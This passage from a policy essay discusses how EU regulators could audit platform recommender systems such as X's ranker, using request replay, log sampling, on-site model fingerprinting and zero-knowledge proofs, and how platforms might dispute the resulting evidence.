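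P(miss) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a platform used a different model for 1% of requests, an auditor who replayed 300 requests would miss it about 5% of the time. At 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 replays for the same confidence. Scores may differ slightly because of rounding, so the auditor has to agree on a tolerance with the platform beforehand. X's ranker suits this check because its prediction for a post doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch.

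Storing the logs is the main cost. If a platform handles a billion requests a day and each takes 100 kilobytes to store, one day's logs would take up 100 terabytes. The platform could keep all the logs for a day, let the regulator name a random sample and then delete the rest. The regulator must choose the sample only after the platform has stored the logs, because otherwise the platform could tailor the logs it knows will be inspected.

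The platform could still fake the log. To guard against this, the auditor can include requests from test accounts and from volunteers who donated their feeds, then check that the log matches what they were shown. Bekavac and Palmieri's study of the research tools is the closest demonstration of this check on real platforms, although it tested whether data was complete rather than the identity of a model.

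**On-site access.** Inspectors can visit the data centre, choose some of the machines that are serving users and fingerprint the model loaded in their memory. A surprise visit gives the platform little time to swap the model. The inspectors would need engineers who know the system, and the visit would check only the model running at that time.

The most ambitious precedent comes from the United States, where TikTok, to reassure officials, arranged for the software company Oracle to host its American service and review its source code. TikTok said it had spent about $1.5 billion on the project, which also covered separate storage for American users' data. Since January 2026 a new joint venture has been responsible for retraining the recommender on American data in Oracle's cloud. These arrangements are much more intrusive than anything in the DSA, and an audit would need only a small part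 of them, so platforms can hardly claim that outside supervision of a recommender is impossible.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a platform prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The platform first commits to the model. For each score the auditor wants to check, it then produces a mathematical proof, which the auditor can verify, that the committed weights give that score for that input.

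The computer scientist Daniel Kang proposed this for Twitter's feed in 2023, after the company published its code. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues produced such proofs for simple recommenders, including proofs that a model came from a particular set of training data. Producing a proof takes far longer than making the prediction. If one proof took a minute on one machine, proving the scores of all 2,000 candidates for a single request would take about 33 hours, while proving a random sample of 300 would take five hours.

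A zero-knowledge proof of this kind doesn't show that the input was a real user's history or that the score decided what the user saw. It also hides the activations, which an auditor needs for a probe or a feature dictionary. These proofs are therefore more useful to outsiders who will never get access to the model than to an auditor who already has it. For the yearly audit, fingerprints, replayed requests and an occasional surprise visit would be cheaper and reveal more.

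### Whether internal access makes resistance harder

Platforms often respond to outside research by saying that it misunderstands their systems. That objection is harder to make about a test run on the platform's own machines. If the profiling test finds that two users still get different scores, the platform's engineers can rerun it and will get the same result. The difference may have an innocent cause, but the engineers would have to identify it.

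Evidence from probes and dictionaries is much easier to attack. A platform could dispute the name of a feature, the questionnaire behind a "distress" label, the size of an ablation or the choice of users, and some of these objections would be right. X disputed far simpler evidence, saying that the Commission had looked closely at too few rejected applications and that a survey of researchers was unrepresentative. It also complained about the laptops on which its advisers read the Commission's file, two of which had crashed.

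In the dispute over access to the file, the Commission let X's outside advisers read about 3,800 documents in a closed room for five days, but barred X's own employees. The advisers could have asked for more time but didn't. If the evidence came from a ranker instead, the platform would already have the model and the record of every test run on it, so it could hardly say that it hadn't seen the main evidence. It could still demand details of the test accounts used to check the model, and the Commission would want to keep those details secret for the next audit.

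Fabbri points out that the case against X rested mostly on evidence that outsiders could in principle reproduce. Evidence from inside a model should be similarly reproducible. Before seeing the model, the auditor should write down the test and the result that would count as a failure. The auditor should also keep the code so that the platform and a court's expert can repeat the test. A finding that depends on a feature's name needs a further test, such as a live experiment, before anyone treats it as proof of a breach.

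A platform may refuse the test altogether, but a regulator can prove a refusal much more easily than it can prove that a feed harms people. The Commission opened the access case and the recommender case against X on the same day in December 2023. It fined X over access within two years, and the recommender case is still open.
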